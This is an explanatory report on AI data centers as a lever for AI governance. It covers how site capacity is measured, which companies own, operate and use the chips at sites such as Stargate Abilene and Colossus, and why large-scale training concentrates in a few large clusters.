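# Data centers as a point for governing AI, and why training concentrates in them

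## What is an AI data center, and how is its size measured?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses large numbers of processors specialized for AI, along with the power supply, cooling and networks they need. AI companies develop large models in these facilities and run the finished models there for users. Data centers are in the middle of a supply chain. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell hardware to the companies that equip them, and AI developers use the resulting computing power (called *compute* from here on). This position interests people who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements that might keep AI development safe. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, suggests that data centers may offer an opportunity to monitor and regulate AI development. Whether they do depends partly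 on what a site contains, who owns each part of it, and how its compute can be measured.

Most data centers have little to do with AI. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide, most of them used for services such as banking, messaging and video. Only about 335 to 1,325 had a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW), enough at the time to host a large AI system, and only a small fraction of those hosted one. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a public database of the biggest AI sites, counts buildings as one AI data center if they are within roughly 10 km of each other, share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run AI hardware. The buildings need not be networked together, so "one data center" in these statistics does not always mean one machine.

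### From the chip to the campus

The basic unit of an AI data center is the AI chip. It may be an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, a type of chip first developed for drawing images) or a cloud company's own design, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and these chips perform enormous numbers of them in parallel. The Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts.

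Chips sit in servers, which are computers without a screen or keyboard. A server also contains general-purpose processors, more memory and network cards, which all use electricity. The H100 server in Pilz and Heim's calculations holds eight chips and has a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1,275 watts per chip. An estimate of a site's power needs based only on the chip's 700 watts will therefore be far too low.

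Servers are mounted in racks, cabinets that supply power and network connections. In recent AI hardware, the rack has become almost a single large computer. One common Nvidia model holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The chips are close together because they constantly exchange data, and short links are faster. In Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, each GPU has 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the other chips in the rack and 0.45 terabytes per second to everything outside it.

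Optical fiber and network switches join many racks into a cluster, a set of chips that can work together on one job. An industry expert told Pilz and Heim that this networking equipment can cost almost as much as the computing hardware. A building can hold several clusters, and a campus can hold several buildings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that operators may also divide a site among customers or run many jobs on it at once. The size of a data center is therefore an upper limit on what any one job there can use.

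The rest of the facility keeps the racks running. Electricity arrives at high voltage from the grid, a power plant on the site (often gas turbines), or both. A substation lowers the voltage, and distribution equipment carries the power to the racks. If the supply fails, batteries take over for the first few minutes, and backup generators, usually diesel, start up if the outage lasts longer.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. At 100 kilowatts per rack, fans and air conditioning can no longer remove the heat fast enough, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit. Outdoor equipment then releases the heat into the air. Some sites use chillers, which work like refrigerators and blow outside air over their coils. Others add cooling towers, which evaporate water. This equipment is large enough that analysts can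 estimate a site's capacity from satellite images.

Fiber lines also connect the site to the internet. Distance to the user adds little delay, at least for chatbots. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a leading model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words.

### Who owns the building and who owns the chips

Pilz and Heim divide a data center into the supporting infrastructure (the building, power, cooling, security and outside connections), the hardware, and the compute that the hardware produces. A different company can control each. In the simplest case, one firm owns the building and the hardware and uses the compute itself. A cloud company also owns its hardware, often in its own building, but rents the compute to customers over the internet. Under *colocation*, one company runs the building, power and cooling, and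 another installs its own hardware there. The hardware owner may itself be a cloud company.

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, different companies build, own and use the data center. Crusoe, a data center developer, is building it, Epoch AI lists the cloud company Oracle as the owner, and OpenAI, whose name the project carries, is the user. A rule for "the data center" would have to specify which company it applies to, because they control different things. In a colocation building, for example, the operator controls the power supply and physical access, but its customers run the servers. Pilz and Heim cite estimates, which they call uncertain, that 50 to 70% of all data center hardware was in buildings run by the hardware's owner. Their impression in 2023 was that most large AI clusters were also in such buildings.

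### Training and inference

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. *Training* is the computation that sets them. In the first stage, pre-training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the program scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *Inference* is running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to produce answers or actions.

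Training needs many chips mainly because it takes so much arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), took about 500 trillion trillion (5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) operations to train. A 2024 iPad Pro would need around 400,000 years to do that many, if it had enough memory. A single H100 running at its theoretical maximum would need about 8,000 years. Finishing within months requires splitting the work among tens of thousands of chips. Each adjustment of the parameters draws on results from across the cluster, so the chips also need fast links to one another.

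Memory is a second reason, and it applies to inference as well. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs 13 H100s just to store it. Training requires storing several more numbers for each parameter. Once the model is loaded, a single answer takes little computation, but a popular service has to produce many answers at once. Different users' requests do not depend on each other, so a company can spread inference over many separate clusters more easily than it can spread training. Pilz and Heim note that the same clusters typically do both kinds of work, so one cannot tell from a site's hardware which kind it is doing.

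### Units, and how to convert between them

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The two units differ in the same way as kilometers and kilometers per hour, but people often confuse them because manufacturers abbreviate FLOP per second as "FLOPS".

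Sites contain different kinds of chips, so analysts often convert everything into H100-equivalents: the number of H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases this on calculations with 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that saves time and memory, because most leading training runs use it as far as Epoch AI can tell. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes *sparsity*, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data and that training runs mostly do without. Halving it gives the standard value:

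1 H100-equivalent = 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second

Each GPU in the Vera Rubin rack reaches 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or 8.8 H100-equivalents, so the whole rack counts as about 640. But with 16-bit numbers, the same GPU is only about four times as fast as an H100, and it has 3.6 times the memory. A regulation that counted hardware in "H100s" would have to state the number format, or the count could be off by a factor of two.

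Companies rarely publish the speed of their clusters. Electrical power is easier to find out, so it serves as the other common measure of size. *IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, without cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI converts as follows:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14, where the last factor covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.
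- Total facility power = IT power × 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or × 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence about the site.

These are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because equipment stands idle or undergoes maintenance.

One example is Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. A securities filing described its first cluster as roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes the 210 MW to mean server power. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power, and applying the default factor of 1.4 would give about 335 MW for the whole facility. Each processor counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the cluster totals 278,000 H100-equivalents.

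The amount of compute a megawatt supports varies, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. By these formulas, one megawatt of IT power supports nearly 700 H100s. At Colossus 2 as a whole, one megawatt supports about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's specification for a 100 MW site with 40,000 GPUs in Vera Rubin racks works out to about 3,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A limit on a site's power would therefore permit more compute with each generation of chips.

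### A typical site in 2023 and the largest in 2026

Pilz and Heim estimated that a typical new data center in 2023 had a capacity of about 20 MW and could host around 16,000 H100s. They divided 20 MW by the power of an eight-chip server, which leaves no power for cooling, and they call the estimate simplified. Using Epoch AI's estimates of overhead power, the same building would hold closer to 10,000, which was still a lot at the time. Epoch AI believes OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer that Pilz and Heim mention, has about 13,000 A100s and a capacity of 10 MW. At that ratio, GPT-4's cluster would have needed something like 19 MW, which one typical new data center could have supplied.

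In late November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest site in Epoch AI's database by both power and compute. The table compares it with the typical site of 2023. The running times, the 2023 IT power and the 2026 facility power come from the formulas above.

| | Typical new data center, 2023 | Colossus 2, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total facility power | about 20 MW | about 1,700 MW |
| IT power | about 14 MW | 1,246 MW |
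| Compute in H100-equivalents | 10,000 to 16,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Time for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (the size of Grok 4's training) at peak speed | 6 to 10 months | 2 days |

Real training runs take considerably longer than the last row shows, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The Colossus 2 figures are estimates. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

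The comparison exaggerates the growth somewhat, because it sets a typical site against the largest. The leading AI data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The capacity of the largest site has still grown roughly fifteenfold in under two and a half years, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

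Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2's chips: the site's owner, SpaceXAI; the rival AI developer Anthropic; and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. The site's total of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents doesn't show how much computing power each one gets.

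## Who stands between the chip maker and the AI developer?

Half a dozen or more companies can stand between the designer of an AI chip and a person who types a question into a chatbot, and each knows and controls different things. It matters which of them a law binds, because a company can only report what it knows and stop what it controls.

### The path of a chip

Google designs the TPU, Broadcom turns the design into a layout a factory can make, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces it, according to Trendflows' *Anthropic's $30B Run-Rate and the 3.5 GW TPU Pact*. Other companies then build AI chips into servers and racks. A chip vendor may sell directly to one of these server assemblers, as Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Owners*, so the vendor's sales records don't always show who will run the hardware. After installation, a chip may stay in the same rack for years while the right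 to use it passes from one user to another.

The table gives the usual division of roles. Contracts vary, and one company often fills several rows.

| Party | What it sells | Title to the chip | Physical access | What it can know about the chip's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips | Until the sale | Little after the sale | The chip's specifications, but not its workload |
| Factory | Manufacturing | Rarely | During production | Nothing |
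| Server maker | Servers and racks | Sometimes, briefly | During assembly and repairs | Who ordered the servers, and how many |
| Chip owner | A lease, or computing capacity | Yes | Only if it also runs the servers | Little, unless it is also the provider |
| Facility operator | Space, power and cooling | No | Controls entry to the building | Power draw, heat, who comes and goes |
| Compute provider | Use of the chips | Usually | Yes, to the servers | The customer, the number of chips, the hours |
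| AI developer | Access to its models | Rarely | Rarely | Which model is running, and whether it is in training |
| Developer's customer | Its own products, if any | No | No | Its own requests and the answers |

The developer knows the most about the work, but other companies often own the chips and control access to the building.

Legal title can also be a poor guide to who is in charge. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion in debt for more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems meant for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, the borrower is a dedicated company that owns the hardware, and Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt but pays only after a default. An Anthropic subsidiary also has an equipment lease with Broadcom, which will accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes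 in place of cash rent, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A duty on "the owner of the chips" could therefore fall on a company that exists to hold assets and repay lenders and probably has no engineers at the site.

A compute provider knows at least who its customer is and how much capacity the customer has, because it bills for that capacity. It may also learn more. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). All three suppliers compete with Anthropic and have invested in it. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what providers actually see, but it does show that Anthropic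 takes the possibility seriously.

However, no single supplier sees all of Anthropic's work. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to decide which jobs run on which chips at which cloud company. Amazon could count the operations on its own chips, but only Anthropic could add up the total. It is also hard for suppliers to see what the work is for. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), an estimated third or less of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most went to research and development. The suppliers could not work out that split from the hardware, since the same clusters can do both.

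Sometimes a cloud company knows much more, because it runs the developer's model itself. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud. OpenAI may have no operational control over the chips used for this, in which case it can't move them to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this capacity at up to about 25% of the size of the fleet that OpenAI rents for itself. The cloud company then knows which model is running and that the work is inference. It also deals directly with the customer, as the developer otherwise would.

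### The main arrangements

Few developers own their sites. Epoch AI points out that xAI (now SpaceXAI) was the only large independent developer that owned most of the compute it used before SpaceX acquired it. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI divisions of Google and Meta, mostly use hardware that their parent companies own. When one company is the owner, provider and developer, a duty on any of these roles reaches the company that knows what the chips are doing, but no outside supplier can check what it reports.

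OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud providers. They reserve whole buildings or campuses, often for years, unlike a small firm that rents a few servers by the hour. The provider owns and maintains the hardware, and the developer decides what to run on it. Rules that place duties on providers usually target this arrangement, because it puts a second company between the chips and the developer.

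Cloud companies may themselves rent the buildings they use. About 60% of hyperscalers' data center capacity is in buildings they built and own, according to Synergy Research Group figures on longform.social. The rest is presumably in buildings owned by others, often under colocation. Anthropic is moving toward a similar arrangement. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic would depend less on its competitors, but other companies would still control physical access and the power supply.

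Specialist AI clouds, sometimes called neoclouds, rent out AI chips as their main business. CoreWeave is the best known. Newer ones can also sign very large contracts. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* that Anthropic made a $10 billion computing agreement with Volta, which was then seven months old. A rule for compute providers would have to work for companies like Volta as well as for Amazon.

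Some capacity is also rented twice. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents compute from specialist clouds and then rents it to its own customers. The amounts may be large, since Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's filings that one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. If CoreWeave had to identify its customer, it could truthfully name Microsoft without knowing who was using the chips. A rule requiring CoreWeave to identify the final user would work only if Microsoft had to tell CoreWeave who that was.

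### Ownership and use are different statistics

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or the equivalent of 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was its own TPUs, estimated at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The owners of the rest include specialist clouds, other AI companies and Chinese buyers (just over 5%).

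Epoch AI uses "owned" loosely in these figures, without a strict legal test. It credits compute to a technology company even when outside investors hold part of it. It also counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium chip as Amazon's, but it plans to revisit that rule because Broadcom intends to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic. As sales and leases like these grow, the hyperscalers' share will depend more on the definition of ownership.

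The share that a developer uses is harder to estimate, because few developers disclose it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for five large US developers. "Use" means the capacity available to them for research, training and inference, including idle chips. The table gives the figures for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
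|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

(The SpaceXAI row follows the explorer's documentation. The launch announcement had a slightly lower median, 615,000.)

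The OpenAI estimate has the firmest basis. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The Google DeepMind estimate depends on how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's model gives DeepMind a share between about a third and two-thirds of Google's total, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute.

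Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used roughly 20 to 30% of the world's operational AI compute. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the world total. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but buyers had not yet installed all of them. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The newer medians for the three companies add up to about 3.6 million, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million. All five developers in the table together account for 38 to 51%.

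These percentages can't be added to the hyperscalers' 71%, because hyperscalers own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A regulator could reach most AI compute by starting with the five companies that own the most, but much of that compute would be serving advertising systems, small cloud customers and other uses unrelated to the most advanced models. Starting with the five developers would cover perhaps half as much compute, but nearly all of it would be relevant.

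The shares have probably shifted since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years. Ownership is also becoming a less reliable sign of who needs compute. Google, the largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026.

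### Stargate Abilene: a different company in each role

Crusoe built and operates the Abilene campus, where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Oracle delivered the first Nvidia racks in June 2025. Early training and inference ran on Oracle's cloud, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe energizes Abilene data center online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 racks*. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two began operating around November 1, bringing the campus to 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

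A duty on the facility operator would bind Crusoe. Crusoe could report each building's electricity use and who enters it, and could presumably cut the power. But it would have no ordinary way to learn which model was running.

A duty on the chip owner or the compute provider would bind Oracle in either case. Oracle could easily identify the customer, since Epoch AI lists only one. It could also calculate the maximum size of any training run. The site's peak speed is about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, so in 30 days it could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's training. Oracle would therefore know that OpenAI could carry out a very large run there, but it would need OpenAI to tell it, or some way to check the workload, to know whether OpenAI had done so.

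The neighboring sites show that a duty's coverage depends on which role it targets. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* reports that Crusoe is also building next to the original campus, but that Microsoft owns the chips there and is the likely user. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a site that Vantage, another developer, is building about 20 km away. Oracle will again own the chips there, and OpenAI will use them. A duty on Crusoe would therefore miss Vantage's site, and a duty on Oracle would miss Microsoft's, though either would cover the original campus.

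### New Carlisle: Amazon in every role but one

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is part of Project Rainier, its program to supply Anthropic with data centers. Amazon designs and owns the campus's Trainium chips, runs the facility and sells the compute. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, or about 40% of its median estimate of Anthropic's total compute at the time. The campus added the equivalent of roughly another 200,000 H100s in the first half of 2026.

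A law would bind Amazon whether it named the building's operator, the chip owner or the compute provider. Amazon could combine the power data with its server records and its contract with Anthropic. Crusoe and Oracle could each do only part of this. Amazon also knows something about what the capacity is for. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* calls Amazon the company's "primary training partner". But Amazon can't tell from this which run is under way on a given day or what the resulting model can do, so a duty to report those things would have to bind Anthropic.

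Outsiders know less about who uses the site. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user because, according to many reports, Amazon built the campus for it. Amazon also has a large site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is likely the only user there too, but is less certain. Amazon could check its own records to see who uses each site.

### Colossus 1: a change of user without a change of owner

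SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its Grok models and used the data center itself until May 2026. Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI had all of the capacity until then, which was 200,000 GPUs of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, or about 276,000 H100-equivalents. During that period, duties on the data center's owner and on the AI developer would have bound the same corporate group.

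SpaceX then rented the whole site to Anthropic. Bloomberg's reporting, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, points to mismatched chips and delays in the links to SpaceX's other data centers as the reason. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

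After the deal, a duty on the chip owner or provider would still bind SpaceX, while a duty on the developer would bind Anthropic. SpaceX knows the hardware well because it trained its own models on it, and it can measure the site's power use. But it no longer chooses what work the hardware does. Because SpaceX competes with Anthropic, it has an interest in finding out what that work is, and Anthropic has good reason to show it as little as possible.

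The handover required no new building and no transfer of the chips, so a public register of sites and their owners would not have changed. A register of users would have needed a new entry and, because of the 90-day notice period, could need another within a few months.

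## Why is large-scale training done in so few places?

The sites in Abilene, New Carlisle and Memphis each hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A developer could in principle rent the same number in small lots around the world, but that works much better for inference than for training, because slow links between sites would leave the training chips waiting for each other's results. Power supply, fixed costs and the value of flexible capacity also favor large sites, and the price of the hardware limits how many companies can own one.

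### One step of training

A training run repeats the same cycle, called a step, hundreds of thousands of times or more. In each step, the model predicts a batch of training text, and the program works backward from the error to calculate a gradient for every parameter. The gradient measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. The program then uses the gradients to update all the parameters at once.

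Training batches are large. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, used batches of 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) for much of its training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Groups of chips divide each batch between them, and each group calculates gradients from its share. All the groups then have to average their gradients and make the same update. If each group used only its own gradients, the copies of the model would drift apart, and the company would end up with many poorly trained models.

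In the usual method, synchronous training, no group of chips starts the next step until every group has finished the current one, so the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole run. Meta found that a single slow GPU could delay thousands of others.

### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism means copying the model and dividing the batch among the copies. It isn't enough on its own, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes three other methods, which divide the model itself.

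Each of a model's many layers multiplies its input by very large tables of numbers. Under tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of a table and calculate part of the result. The chips must add their partial results together before the next multiplication can begin.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of a model on different chips. Each chip only passes its results to the next, so little data moves, but chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. In a simple schedule with *p* stages and a batch cut into *m* pieces, chips are idle for (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. Llama 3's training used 16 stages. With that many stages, chips in a simple schedule would be idle 48% of the time if the batch were cut into 16 pieces, and 19% if it were cut into 64. Better schedules can remove most of the remaining idle time.

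Some models have layers that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips and sends each token's data to the chips that hold its experts.

The table compares the four methods. The last column applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to an illustrative model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 4,096 chips. There are 64 copies of the model, each copy has 8 pipeline stages, and 8 chips share each stage. (The model has 100 layers with a width of 12,288, an inner width four times that, and a batch of 4 million tokens.)

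| Method | What chips exchange | How often | Numbers received per step, all chips together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 15 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results | Several times in every layer | 140 trillion |
| Pipeline | Finished results of a stage | At each boundary between stages | 0.7 trillion |
| Expert | Each token's data | In most layers | 9 trillion, if every layer had experts on 8 chips |

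Tensor parallelism is by far the most demanding because it moves the most data and the chips can't continue until each exchange finishes. In this example there are four exchanges per layer, or 400 in a row each time a piece of the batch passes forward and backward through the model. Within a server, an exchange takes about 10 microseconds, so all 400 take 4 milliseconds. If the chips were as far apart as Texas and New York, signal travel time alone would add five seconds to each pass, and a step contains many passes.

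Developers therefore decide how to divide the work based on how far apart the chips are. For Llama 3, Meta had the eight GPUs in each server share each layer's calculations. Sixteen of these groups formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines worked on different parts of the batch, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. Only the division between pipelines, each a copy of the model, could tolerate long delays.

Meta kept to the same principle when it moved to about 100,000 GPUs, which no longer fit in one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. The company keeps each copy of the model, which may occupy thousands of GPUs, inside one building and sends only gradients between buildings. The engineering case for keeping chips close together is therefore strongest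 for chips that share a copy. The copies can be further apart if the links between them carry enough data.

### How long an exchange of gradients takes

If a model has one trillion parameters and each gradient takes two bytes, the gradients total 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending them once takes 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, a typical speed for a home connection, but 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link.

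A full exchange takes about twice as long, because the participants first have to add up their gradients and then each of them needs the total. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that with *N* participants, each must receive at least 2(*N* − 1)/*N* numbers per gradient, which is close to two when *N* is large.

The last column below multiplies the time by 1.2 million, the number of steps in Meta's planned schedule for Llama 3.

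| Connection | One transfer | Full exchange | 1.2 million full exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 89 hours | 12,000 years |
| One 400 Gbit/s link | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 3 years |
| 1,000 such links in parallel | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 27 hours |

The third row is closest to what happens inside a cluster. Each GPU in the Llama 3 cluster had its own 400-gigabit connection, and a GPU needs to exchange gradients only for its own slice of the model, so thousands of links work at once. Software can also send some gradients while the chips are still calculating others, so the chips spend less time waiting.

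By this arithmetic, training a model of this size with this method isn't feasible over ordinary internet connections, but it may be feasible across two data centers linked by dedicated fiber. Steps in Meta's 100,000-GPU runs last about 20 seconds. Moving 32 terabits in that time takes 1.6 terabits per second, or four 400-gigabit links. The actual requirement would be higher, because most gradients become available only toward the end of a step, but a large company could meet it. Some training methods also reduce how much the sites need to communicate.

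### Failures and lost time

Another weakness of synchronous training is that one failed GPU can force the whole job to stop and restart from its last saved state. Over 54 days of Llama 3's training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, about one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and similar work, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the rest. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the restarts and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

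Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. If 100,000 network links last five years each on average, one of them will fail about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate of less than half an hour between failures for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

Restarting also takes longer with more GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta achieved 95 to 97% effective training time with 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000, they put failures at one every 18 minutes and recovery at up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. Their solution is to restart only the copy of the model running on the failed GPU while the others continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the interruption to 3 minutes, which they calculate would raise effective training time to 80%. They checked the effect on model quality only with 256 GPUs, where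 they found no significant harm.

The 44% figure may be too low. At 32,000 GPUs, the same team recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that rate implies one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and the old method would also achieve about 80%. Either servers fail more often in bigger clusters, or the estimate of one failure every 18 minutes overstates the failure rate.

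Even when nothing breaks, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The GPUs that trained Llama 3 reached 38 to 43% of their theoretical peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The share fell from 43% to 41% when Meta doubled the number of GPUs from about 8,000 to 16,000. When interruptions are included, the run achieved somewhat more than a third of the cluster's peak performance.

Failures are one reason to avoid huge clusters, since each additional chip can fail and stop the others. But failures also make fast local links more valuable. In Meta's new method, a group of thousands of GPUs that has just restarted must fetch the model's current state from other GPUs within tens of seconds, or it will fall behind the rest of the run.

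### How large a run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month training run could be with 2024 hardware. They used a theoretical model because an experiment would have required millions of GPUs. The model has two limits.

Data movement sets the lower of the two limits. An H100 can perform about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. To stay busy, it has to use each byte many times, so it needs to work on blocks of roughly 900 by 900 numbers. Dividing a job among more chips makes each chip's blocks smaller, and beyond some point the chips spend more time moving numbers than calculating. For H100s, the authors estimate that efficiency falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, which is 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

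A bigger batch would give the chips more work to divide, but it only helps up to a point called the critical batch size. Past that point, the gradients are already accurate enough that more text per step hardly improves them. Nobody knows exactly how the critical batch size changes as models grow. A more optimistic assumption, taken from work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, raises the compute limit to 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, so the lower figure is a best guess that could be far off.

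The second limit comes from delays that no number of chips can remove:

- In the authors' simplified model, 100 layers require 400 multiplications one after another in each step.
- Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months then allow about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is roughly 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens.
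- A common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters, and its training takes about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

This limit is far away, but the lower one, estimated at 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, is much closer. If all the chips at Colossus 2 could work on one job at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, nearly half the lower limit. That limit is probably higher for newer hardware, because the estimate assumes fast links among groups of only eight GPUs, while current racks join 72. If such links connected every H100 in the cluster, the limit would rise to about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. However, the model ignores failures.

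Both calculations assume good connections between all the chips. With slower links between distant sites, efficiency would start to fall at a smaller size unless the training method also changed.

### The economic reasons for large sites

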